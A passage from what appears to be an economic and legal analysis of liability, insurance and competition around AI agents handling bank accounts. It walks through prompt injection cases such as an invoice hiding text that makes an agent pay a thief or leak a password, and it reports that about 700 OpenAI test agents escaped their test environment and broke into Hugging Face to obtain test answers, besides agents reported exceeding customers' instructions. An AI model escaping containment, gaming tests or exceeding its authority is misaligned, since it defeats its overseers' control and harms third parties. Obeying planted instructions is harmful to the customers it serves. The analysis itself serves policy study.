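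Blocking is unlikely to catch every agent. *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a commentary in Digital Transactions, points out that banks built their fraud controls on the assumption that a human is behind every session. An agent that types the customer's password into the customer's own browser may look much like the customer. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an October Axios report that some agents had reached JPMorgan accounts and appeared to go beyond their instructions, but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Banks therefore also need a rule for agents that get through.

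### The November terms

Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement in November, in which it cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent a password or other access to the account, Citi treats "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". It also treats as authorized the actions of anyone else who uses the password after it has been "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed". Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether such actions were valid, even if they contradict what the customer told the agent, and it leaves monitoring the agent to the customer.

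The Korean journalist 송 (2026) describes the other banks' changes in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. The table combines them with the October limits.

| Bank | Outside agents' access | Who answers for what they do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked, October 13 | Customer, under a policy announced in October |
| Bank of America | Limited, mid-October | Rules in preparation; on October 27 the bank told customers not to share passwords with AI assistants |
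| Citi | Read-only, through some data services | Customer, even after a leak (November) |
| PNC | Not reported | Customer (November 18) |
| Citizens | Not reported | Customer (email sent the same week) |
| Wells Fargo | Bank may block some tools | Bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's (November 24) |

A Citi spokesperson told reporters that the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing passwords and to make clear that they are responsible for what happens through an agent. Part of the change is a clarification, since an existing section of Citi's agreement already treats any use of a customer's password, by anyone, as authorized. Wells Fargo's May *Online Access Agreement* (2026) similarly made customers responsible for all transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". In its November summary, *We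 Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank reserves the right to treat an AI tool's requests "as if they came directly from you".

Citi's new section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides. A customer who wants an agent but fears the liability therefore has a reason to choose one of Citi's.

### What Regulation E protects

A bank can't decide by contract alone who bears a loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, limit what consumers can lose to "unauthorized" electronic transfers. Suppose a thief steals a customer's password and takes $5,000. If the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, the customer loses at most $50. A slower report can raise that to $500, and a customer who ignores bank statements for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after that. If the transfer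 counts as authorized, the customer loses the full $5,000.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an "access device", such as a card, code or password, the person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official interpretation applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. If a woman lends her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $100 and he takes $500, she bears the full $500.

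In other respects the law favors consumers. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Carelessness doesn't raise the limit on a consumer's liability, even for someone who writes a PIN on the card. When a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer, the bank must investigate. No agreement can waive rights under the Act, so Citi's refusal to investigate can't remove that duty where Regulation E applies. Citi partly acknowledges such limits by making an exception for applicable law in its clause on agents' mistakes. Its sentence on leaked passwords has no such exception, but the Act would still override it.

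The terms could still change what happens in practice. Many customers who read that they authorized a transfer will not dispute it, and the bank will at first refuse the claims of those who do.

### Whether a hijacked agent fits

Congress and the regulators wrote these rules with human helpers in mind. An AI agent can lose a customer's money in at least three ways, and the rules apply differently to each.

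| What happens | Likely result for a consumer under Regulation E | Result under Citi's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong company | Customer probably pays | Customer pays |
| An injection makes the agent reveal the password, and a thief logs in | Bank probably pays all but the capped amount | Customer pays |
| An injection makes the agent itself pay the thief | Unclear | Customer pays |

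The easiest case is when the agent simply makes a mistake, and the customer probably pays for it. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, and an agent is neither. A court might treat the company behind the agent as the person who received the password, which would make the customer liable, as with the brother who was given the card. Or it might treat the agent as the customer's own tool, like a browser, so that the customer initiated the transfer.

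The customer has a much better case when a thief tricks the agent into leaking the password, and this is where Citi's terms seem most likely to fail in court. The thief is a person, has no authority, and never received the password from the customer. The official interpretation also counts a transfer as unauthorized if the person making it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. A bank could reply that this thief tricked the agent, not the consumer. But the exception for helpers covers only people the consumer gave the password to, and it is hard to see how that could include a stranger who stole it from a helper.

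If the agent makes the payment, the outcome may depend on who "initiated" it. The customer can argue that the attacker did, by choosing the payee and writing the instruction, and that the agent was only the means, much as malware on a laptop would be. The bank can argue that the payment came from an agent the customer had given access to, and that software should get no exception because the official interpretation makes none for a co-worker who is fooled into exceeding their authority. Both arguments are reasonable, and a cautious lawyer would probably not rely on either.

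No court or regulator appears to have tested the point, and as of late November no US agency had taken a public position, according to reports collected by 송. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how customers authorize an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong.

Coverage also depends on the type of payment, because the Act excludes most wire transfers. New York's attorney general has sued Citi over customers whose accounts scammers took over. According to SecurityWeek, she argues that the Act requires Citi to reimburse them and that the bank is exploiting a loophole to refuse. An attacker who can choose how an agent sends money might therefore also determine whether the victim has a claim.

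Regulation E does not protect business accounts. State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally let a bank hold a business responsible for a payment, even one that a thief ordered, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. A bookkeeping firm whose agent pays bills from the firm's own account would therefore have carried most of this risk before November. If the agent logs in to a client's account with the client's password, however, the bank will hold the client responsible. The client then has to recover the money from the firm, and the firm's share of the loss depends on their contract and on whether the client sues.

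### Cash machines in Britain and America

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, described a similar dispute between banks and customers over cash machines in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible without access to the bank's systems.

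Anderson reports that the British rule led to a wave of fraud, even though it gave customers every reason to guard their cards. British banks grew careless because they could dismiss complaints. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Most of the thefts he studied took little skill. In one scheme, criminals watched customers enter their PINs, picked up discarded receipts that showed the full account number, and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A bank could have stopped this by printing fewer digits on its receipts.

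Anderson recounts the case of Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer who denied making withdrawals that the bank's records attributed to her. In 1980 a New York court believed her over the bank's records, reasoning that an honest customer could otherwise face an impossible burden of proof.

Anderson's evidence is a set of case histories and a comparison between a few countries, so other national differences may explain part of the gap. His explanation is still persuasive, because British banks controlled the machines, cards and records and so could fix the weakness, but did not pay for the losses it caused.

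The parallel with agents is weaker here because a bank doesn't run its customer's outside agent. It can't scan the emails and web pages the agent reads, choose its model or remove any of its tools. If banks had to refund every loss, they couldn't respond as American banks did, by repairing their own equipment. They might instead block agents more aggressively, which would prevent injections but also deprive customers of the agents' benefits.

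The parallel is stronger on evidence. A customer whose agent has been hijacked may have no evidence of it except a payment made with the right password, whereas Judd could at least testify that she was somewhere else. The agent's maker holds the record of what the agent read, and the bank holds the record of the login. Under Citi's agreement, the bank's records are conclusive about what happened online unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary.

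### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

The least-cost avoider could be the agent's maker, the bank or the customer. A customer who uses a consumer product like Muse is in one sense its deployer, but the maker decides what to scan. Raising the customer's share of the loss therefore doesn't directly change that decision.

If a customer's agent reads 10,000 texts a month, with the risks and costs of the running example, attacks would cost $10 a month on average without scanning. Scanning every text would cost $4.20 a month, including false alarms, and prevent $8 of harm. Customers who bear the whole loss should be glad to pay $4.20 extra a month for an agent that scans. But they can't see whether an agent scans, and a maker that bears none of the loss saves $4.20 a month per customer by skipping the scans.

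That is the best case for putting the loss on the maker, which can also train the model to resist injections. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a broader version of the argument to a House committee in September, according to 东方财富网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). He opposed giving AI labs immunity and thought the best way to ensure safety was to make developers answer for their products. At present they may not have to: Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, says nobody has to repay a customer whose agent loses $10,000 on a botched currency trade. But the maker doesn't know which payments are unusual for the account, which limits its ability to prevent losses. Some agents are also free software, with no company behind them to pay.

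The bank knows which payments are unusual and has the last chance to stop them. It can hold a payment to a new payee until the customer approves it on a separate device, as Citi may already do for wires. If an agent pays two new payees a month and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals cost the customer 60 cents a month at the earlier rate of one cent a second. If the whole $10 loss came through such payments, approvals would be worth the customer's time as long as they prevented more than 6% of it. They also work against injections that no scanner would recognize. They would fail if the customer approved everything out of habit or if the attacker's invoice looked genuine, and they don't prevent data theft.

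Banks already protect some equipment they don't own. Many check customers' phones and browsers for signs of tampering, and some analyze how a person types. Britain also makes banks refund many victims of payment fraud who sent the money themselves.

The case for making customers liable is that they can make choices nobody else can. Only the customer knows what the agent was supposed to do. The customer can keep $200 in a separate account for the agent and leave the savings out of its reach, which limits the loss however clever the attack. A refund rule would create moral hazard by giving customers less reason to take such precautions.

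The customer can also refuse to use an agent, but on Apollo's figures, a household that leaves $10,000 in an average checking account gives up $320 to $490 in interest a year. Monitoring the agent is no better, since someone who has to check everything it does might as well do the work. And if Wurster is right that customers don't control their agents, customers who are held liable may learn to give an agent less money, but not how to make it safer.

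These precautions mostly add to one another, so a rule that puts the entire loss on one party gives the others too little reason to take theirs. The November terms give customers a strong reason to limit what an agent can reach, but they give the bank less reason to question a strange payment and the maker almost no new reason to scan. It might be better for the bank to refund losses above a fixed amount, then recover the money from the maker if the agent had followed a planted instruction. Customers would still have a reason to be careful, because they would bear losses up to that amount. The maker would have to keep records of what its agents read, or pay whenever it could not show what went wrong.

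Banks have more leverage over agent developers than customers do. A customer can't negotiate with Meta, but a bank can refuse Muse access until Meta accepts a share of the losses or proves that it scans for prompt injection. Bank of America is already drafting liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. Whether those rules lead to more scanning will depend on how much of the losses the bank asks developers to bear and how much it can still leave with customers.

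## Insurance for losses caused by agents

When neither the bank nor the agent's maker will pay, a deployer may claim on its insurance. Suppose a thief emails the bookkeeping firm a false invoice and hides text in it stating that a regular supplier has changed banks. The agent logs in to a client's business account, as it does every week, and pays the thief $40,000. The client's bank refuses a refund, so the client demands the money from the firm.

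### One false invoice, four policies

General liability insurance is the least useful kind for these losses. It covers injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Stolen money is none of these, so the insurer would refuse the claim even if no AI had been involved.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), fits best because it covers clients' claims that a firm did its work badly. But it pays only if the firm is liable. To establish liability, the client might have to show that a careful bookkeeper would have confirmed the new bank details by phone. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could help the client by extending to AI agents the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. However, if the firm's terms of service validly assign such losses to clients,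 the firm isn't liable and the insurance doesn't pay.

Cyber insurance usually requires a security event, such as unauthorized access, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). An insurer could argue that there was none here, because the thief never entered the firm's network. He emailed an address that accepts messages from anyone, and the agent used a password the client had given it. The firm could respond that text that takes control of its software is an intrusion, much like malware. Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, writes that standard policies commonly cover attacks by people using AI, but exclude or don't address harm done by the customer's own AI tools. A prompt injection fits both categories, because the attacker does the harm through the customer's own agent.

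Crime insurance covers stolen money, but many policies exclude money that the victim handed over voluntarily, even if the victim was tricked. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the insurer could argue that the payment was voluntary because the firm authorized the agent to pay invoices. Firms can often buy extra cover for employees who are tricked into sending money, but it may not apply to agents, since they aren't employees. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial real estate firm that tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but needed a special policy.

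| Policy | Best argument for payment | Likely reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | None | Stolen money is not injury or property damage |
| Professional liability | The firm paid the wrong person | The firm wasn't liable, or the policy excludes AI |
| Cyber | Planted text took control of the firm's software | Nobody broke into the network |
| Crime | A thief took the money by fraud | An authorized system sent it voluntarily |

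The firm may not even have all four. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that most businesses don't carry a separate crime policy. The insurer AXA XL published four AI loss scenarios in September, one of them a payment fraud using a deepfake. AXA XL said that each would involve different policies but did not say which, according to Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026).

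Data theft is a simpler case. If the injection had made the agent leak client records, as in EchoLeak, the firm would probably claim first on its cyber policy. CSIS lists privacy and security breaches involving AI among the losses that such policies still cover. However, Salangsang (2026) warns in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a cyber program with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

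### The new exclusions

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for a firm's products and completed work.

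According to the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses", including text and code. An AI agent clearly fits this definition. But the forms apply to general liability, so they don't affect coverage for the false invoice. They would matter more if an injection made an agent publish a libel or damage equipment.

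W.R. Berkley's exclusion is a bigger problem for the bookkeeping firm. The insurer wrote it for professional liability and two kinds of management liability. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes it as barring claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If the firm's professional policy included that wording, the firm would lose its best chance of payment. It could argue that its real mistake was failing to phone the supplier, but the client's complaint would presumably mention the agent.

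It isn't clear how many policies contain such wording. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that regulators had approved over 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives a lower approval rate. It cites the data firm Insuraviews, which found that about 41% of filings from January to April were approved and under 1% rejected. Many of the rest may have been pending. A filing only permits the insurer to use a form. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

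According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting new exclusions specifically for agents. Some insurers' own definitions already include autonomous agents.

An exclusion could make deployers scan more, because they would bear a loss that an insurer would otherwise have paid. That works for a company that can afford the loss. A small bookkeeping firm with $15,000 in the bank can't pay a $40,000 claim, so the exclusion would leave most of the loss with its client.

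### Policies written for AI

Several companies now sell the cover that others are removing. Testudo's policy covers financial losses that third parties suffer because of errors in AI output, so it might pay for the loss of the bookkeeping firm's client. The policy is meant for businesses that use other companies' AI and comes without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The lack of audits makes the policy easier to buy, but unless Testudo verifies scanning some other way, a firm that scans nothing could pay the same premium as one that scans everything.

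Munich Re's aiSure involves testing. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for an AI system, and CSIS explains that the policy pays if the system does worse. This suits a model that gradually gets worse at reading invoices, but it seems a poor fit for prompt injection, because one disastrous payment among 100,000 correct ones would hardly change the error rate.

Fortune's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents and insures them for up to $50 million per customer. AIUC can therefore make security testing a condition of cover. Beazley, an established cyber insurer, asks applicants a standard set of questions about how they govern their AI. AXA XL's generative AI extension covers some losses from a company's own models, such as those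 caused by poisoned training data, but not the use of third-party services. Most deployers of agents rent their models, so the extension would not cover their losses.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Rosanes reports that about 700 agents took part, after organizing themselves on an improvised message board.

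Nobody planted instructions for the agents to read in the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not a prompt injection, and scanning the agents' incoming text would not have revealed an attack. The break-in worried insurers because it had no human attacker. According to Rosanes, most cyber policies require either unauthorized access by a person or malicious code that a person deployed, so it is uncertain whether Hugging Face's policy would cover the loss. The company has not disclosed a claim. A human thief sent the false invoice, which makes that loss easier for an insurer to recognize, but he didn't break in, which makes it harder.

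Insurers' statements in the following months were mixed. In late August, QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, told Reuters that AI was "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and that QBE's cyber policies would still cover conventional incidents caused by AI. Beazley said it was developing new cover. Reuters found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their policy wording rather than excluding AI, although some were discussing exclusions for costly decisions made by agents working as designed.

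By October 6 the Financial Times had reported that insurers were preparing for claims in the millions of dollars, according to a summary in 金融界. Insurers and their lawyers were studying whether they would have to pay if agents' actions led to lawsuits. They were partly concerned that the heads of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, could be sued over their models' behavior, and that directors' and officers' insurance might have to cover those suits. Any such payment would come from the developers' policies and wouldn't cover a bookkeeping firm's loss from a false invoice.

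Some of the strongest warnings come from companies that stand to profit from them. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. PYMNTS reports that some in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI policies.

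### What an insurer can enforce

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the United States. It points to fire insurance, which property owners can't get unless they follow the safety code. An insurer could treat scanning the same way and charge deployers less if they do it.

In the running example, the deployer bears a fifth of the loss, or $200 per million texts, and scanning prevents $160 of that. Suppose an insurance policy pays three-quarters of whatever the deployer loses. If the premium is the same with or without scanning, scanning saves the deployer only $40 and saves the insurer $120. This is moral hazard, because insurance weakens the deployer's incentive to scan, which was already too small. An insurer that could observe the scanning might lower the premium by $120, and the deployer would again gain $160 from scanning.

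The insurer couldn't profitably offer more. Scanning also prevents $640 of harm to people whom the deployer doesn't have to compensate, but the insurer doesn't pay for that harm either. So insurance can only enforce the liability that law and contracts already impose on a deployer. Here the scan costs $420, and even a perfectly informed insurer wouldn't make it worth buying for the deployer.

Monitoring a deployer's scanning also costs money. For a firm whose agent reads 10,000 texts a month, scanning would save the insurer $14.40 a year, far less than the cost of an audit. For a firm whose agents read 100 million texts a month, it would save $144,000 a year, which could pay for a thorough audit. Private regulation is therefore more plausible for big deployers than for small ones.

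In a 2025 survey of the London insurance market that CSIS cites, the Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI. Cloud records of how much text a guardrail checked would help insurers, but an insurer that asked only once a year wouldn't notice if the customer later raised the detection threshold or chose to let text through when the guardrail failed.

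After a loss, the insurer needs to know what the agent read and whether the scan ran. Suppose a firm's policy requires scanning, but the log shows that its agent acted on a false invoice in a PDF the scanner skipped. The insurer could refuse to pay, which would give other deployers a strong reason to check their settings but leave the firm's client without the money. The firm might not have known about the gap, because many scanning products skip documents or tool results by default.

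An insurer that can't tell careful deployers from careless ones also faces adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half its customers scan and half don't, and for simplicity the policy pays the deployer's whole share of losses. Expected claims are $40 per million texts for customers who scan and $200 for those who don't. A single break-even premium would be $120, three times the expected claims of those who scan. If they leave, the premium has to rise to $200. This is the problem in Akerlof's market for lemons, except that here the seller, rather than the buyer, can't see the quality.

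### When one scanner fails everyone

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. An insurer covering 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an injection, should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose all 1,000 use the same scanner, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds wording that gets past it and attacks them all. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If its premiums cover only the average, it could go bankrupt in the bad year, and claims might go unpaid. Real losses would fall between these extremes, since deployers give their agents different permissions. But EchoLeak, a single flaw in Copilot, exposed many of the firms using it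 at once.

Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who says insurers could survive one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. Some insurers therefore exclude events that hit many customers at once. A deployer with such a policy could be covered for an attack that gets past only its own scanner but not for one that gets past many deployers' scanners.

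This also complicates the idea of insurers setting standards. If every insurer required the scanner with the best test results, each customer might be safer, but their losses would become more correlated. An insurer would do better to accept several scanners and give more credit for limits on what agents can do, since those limits still hold when a scanner fails.

### The record of cyber insurance

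In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the lessons of ordinary cyber insurance for AI and concluded, according to CSIS's summary, that such insurance had largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance further attacks.

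CSIS accepts the criticism but, somewhat inconsistently, also says that insurers' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity practice and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist. Both could be true if firms learned to give the answers insurers wanted without becoming much safer. According to CSIS, the failure occurred because insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems and didn't pool data about incidents. Insurers of AI agents have the same problems and even less loss data.

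The old checklists may not help much with AI either. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in that conclusion because her company plans to sell underwriters evidence about AI risks, but an underwriter couldn't learn from a questionnaire about passwords and backups whether a deployer scans its agent's invoices for prompt injection.

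Insurers might have more success with precautions that leave clear records. The Insuraviews presenters expect some AI exclusions to make exceptions for uses that customers disclose and insurers can audit. For the bookkeeping firm, such an exception could require a person to approve every payment to a new bank account. After a $40,000 loss, the insurer could check the payment records for that approval instead of reconstructing everything the agent had read.

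## Whether competition leads firms to check too little: a 2026 model and the surveys

Scanning puts a firm at a disadvantage when rivals compete on price. But a firm whose agent causes fewer losses saves money it can use to win customers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out which effect is stronger when several competing firms rent a language model from one provider.

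### One provider, several rivals

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data, and each agency can then add training of its own. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
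3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

In the basic version, the firms bear the cost of accidents through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider bears none of it and cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

A firm's cost per unit of output is

*a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*,

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The cost with perfect training would be *a*, while *b* is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds training, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces it. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1 because general data helps a travel agency less than its own data does. Tsoy points out that the formula matches one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches.

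A firm and the provider divide the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking the other firms' fees as given. A subscription is a fixed sum and doesn't affect how much the firm produces, but a token-based fee raises the cost of each unit, so the firm produces less and loses sales to its rivals. With ten firms selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each dollar of token fees lowers a firm's profit by about $1.23. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider receives 50 cents of each dollar of gain under a subscription but only 41 cents under token fees.

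### What competition does to safety spending

Each firm aims for a certain level of safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. That level is higher than the one that would maximize the industry's combined profit, because part of what a firm gains from safety comes at its rivals' expense. A travel agency that cuts its accident costs, for example, can expand by taking business from other agencies.

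The table applies Tsoy's formulas to markets of two and ten firms, with *β* set to 1. The last row uses an extension in which accidents also harm people whom the firms don't compensate. It assumes, as in the running example, that firms pay for a fifth of the harm.

| Safety level each firm aims for | Two firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of the level that maximizes industry profit | 115% | 200% |
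| As a share of the best level for firms and consumers, leaving out uncompensated harm | 87% | 103% |
| As a share of the best level for everyone, if firms pay a fifth of the harm | 44% | 49% |

Ten rivals aim for twice the safety that would suit their industry, but less than half of what would be best for everyone. In this example, they would do too much only if they paid for more than about 93% of the harm. (That assumes enough training could prevent all the uncompensated harm. If it can't, safer models have a drawback, because they lower firms' costs, and firms then produce more of everything, including the accidents that training can't prevent.)

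More competition doesn't necessarily mean more safety, either. In the model, each of ten firms sells less than each of two would, so it gains less from training that costs the same however much it sells. As a result, ten firms aim for a safety level about a third lower than two firms do.

The provider pays for all of its training but receives only part of the gain. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the firms still add some training of their own, a provider with equal bargaining power uses about a quarter of the data that would maximize industry profit if it charges subscriptions, and about 17% if it charges token fees. The firms would benefit from jointly paying for more, but they bargain separately, after the provider has spent the money. Amazon bills by the token for many Bedrock models, which produces less safety than subscriptions in Tsoy's model. In other conditions, such as a very competitive market,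 the provider may train too much.

Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily help. Suppose accidents cost a firm $200 per million texts and a new rule moves half of that to the provider. The provider raises its fee by $100, and both sides' profits and the training stay the same. If the provider instead becomes liable for harm that nobody used to pay for, safety spending rises as long as training can prevent most of that harm, but the extra cost lowers profits and output.

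The first result assumes that the provider and the firm bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, which may not hold for scanning. A model provider usually can't see whether a deployer scans its tool results, so it can't easily make scanning a condition of a lower fee. Amazon could do this more easily when it sells a deployer both the model and the scans, because its records show how much text the guardrail checked.

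### How far this applies to scanning

A deployer pays for each text it scans. This removes one effect in Tsoy's model, where a firm with few sales has trouble spreading the cost of checking. The number of rivals doesn't change the deployer's decision about each text. In the running example, scanning a million texts costs the deployer $420 and saves it $160, a net cost of $260, so it would refuse to scan whether it had no rivals or nine.

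Competition makes more difference to a firm that scans anyway, perhaps out of concern for outsiders. Under the same assumptions as before, scanning would add $260 to such a firm's costs in the ten-firm market but reduce its profit by $320, because it would also lose sales. If deployers had to pay more than about 53% of the losses, scanning would lower their costs, and competition would strengthen the incentive to scan rather than the incentive to skip it.

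Setting up the scans is more like Tsoy's safety training. Somebody has to find out who can write to each source and attach a check to each tool. If that takes ten hours at $36 an hour, the $360 equals the cost of seven years of scanning, including false alarms, for a firm whose agent reads 10,000 texts a month. A market divided among many small firms could therefore have less scanning than one with a few large firms, even if scans were nearly free.

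Tsoy's result about the provider probably applies best to prompt injection. A provider that trains its model to resist injections doesn't receive the full benefit, and neither does a vendor that develops a better detector.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become rarer as training data grows. That assumption suits a chatbot that makes accidental errors, but not one under attack, because an attacker looks for whatever the training missed. The firms in the model also lose reputation after an accident, but clients can't punish a bookkeeping firm for a data theft that nobody notices.

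### Risks without a price, and rules that backfire

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect competition to have a much worse effect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time, so firms will find it profitable to deploy agents whose work nobody has checked. The firms keep the gains while society bears an unpriced risk, which they call a "Trojan Horse" externality.

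The results differ from Tsoy's mainly because the models make different assumptions about who pays for the harm. In Tsoy's basic version, every accident costs a firm money, so rivals compete to avoid accidents. Catalini and colleagues assume that much of the harm costs firms nothing, as in the last row of the table above, where firms aim for less than half of the best level. Both papers are theoretical, and which one describes deployers better depends on how much of an injection's harm deployers pay for.

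The argument of Catalini and colleagues applies only partly to scanning. If an agent paid 1,000 invoices in an hour, an employee who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need more than eight hours, which would cost $300 at a cent a second. Scanning them at Amazon's price would cost 32 cents. The shortage of human time therefore affects the review of flagged texts and payments more than the scans themselves. Catalini and colleagues call AI that checks AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. They are mostly concerned with agents that pursue the wrong goal, but the same planted text could also fool both a scanner and an agent.

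In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) warn about correcting the problem with a weak rule. In their model, a provider builds a general-purpose AI to some level of safety, and a specialist firm raises that level before selling the product. The two agree beforehand how to share the revenue. Revenue grows with safety, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

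In their worked example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the two share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the firm's product to reach 0.49, the provider can stop contributing, because the firm will do all the work rather than leave the market. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the firm's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, whenever both sides get a share of the revenue, some weak rule has this effect.

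Rules for both parties can avoid this. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because the firm would earn more by cutting back once the provider had invested.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for firms never backfires by reducing the provider's training, though a very strict one could make firms stop using AI. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' earlier paper to that paper's simpler costs and lack of direct competition. The timing of negotiations probably matters too. In the earlier paper, the two sides agree on shares before the provider invests, so the provider can cut back without losing its share. In Tsoy's model they negotiate afterwards, and a provider that has done less training can't charge as much.

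A scanning rule so mild that most deployers already complied, such as a duty to scan users' messages, could do harm, because providers might respond by putting less effort into training models to resist injections. That would be hard to detect, though a provider's concern for its reputation might prevent it.

### What the surveys counted

Theory can't show how many deployers scan what their agents read, and surveys don't quite show it either. The closest figures for 2026 come from five surveys, none of which asked what share of an agent's incoming text gets scanned:

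- Netskope, a security company, supported Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026).
- The same research firm ran the survey behind Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), and TechInformed gives its sample size and some further results.
- Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, published Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).
- Gravitee (2026) sells software for managing agents. The polling firm Opinion Matters surveyed companies with at least 250 staff for it, according to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*.
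- Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and helped to write the questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Insiders | 1,253 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | Organizations that enforce AI policy mainly by blocking in real time | 23% |
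| Cybersecurity Insiders | Same | Organizations that inspect traffic between programs as rigorously as traffic from users | 14% |
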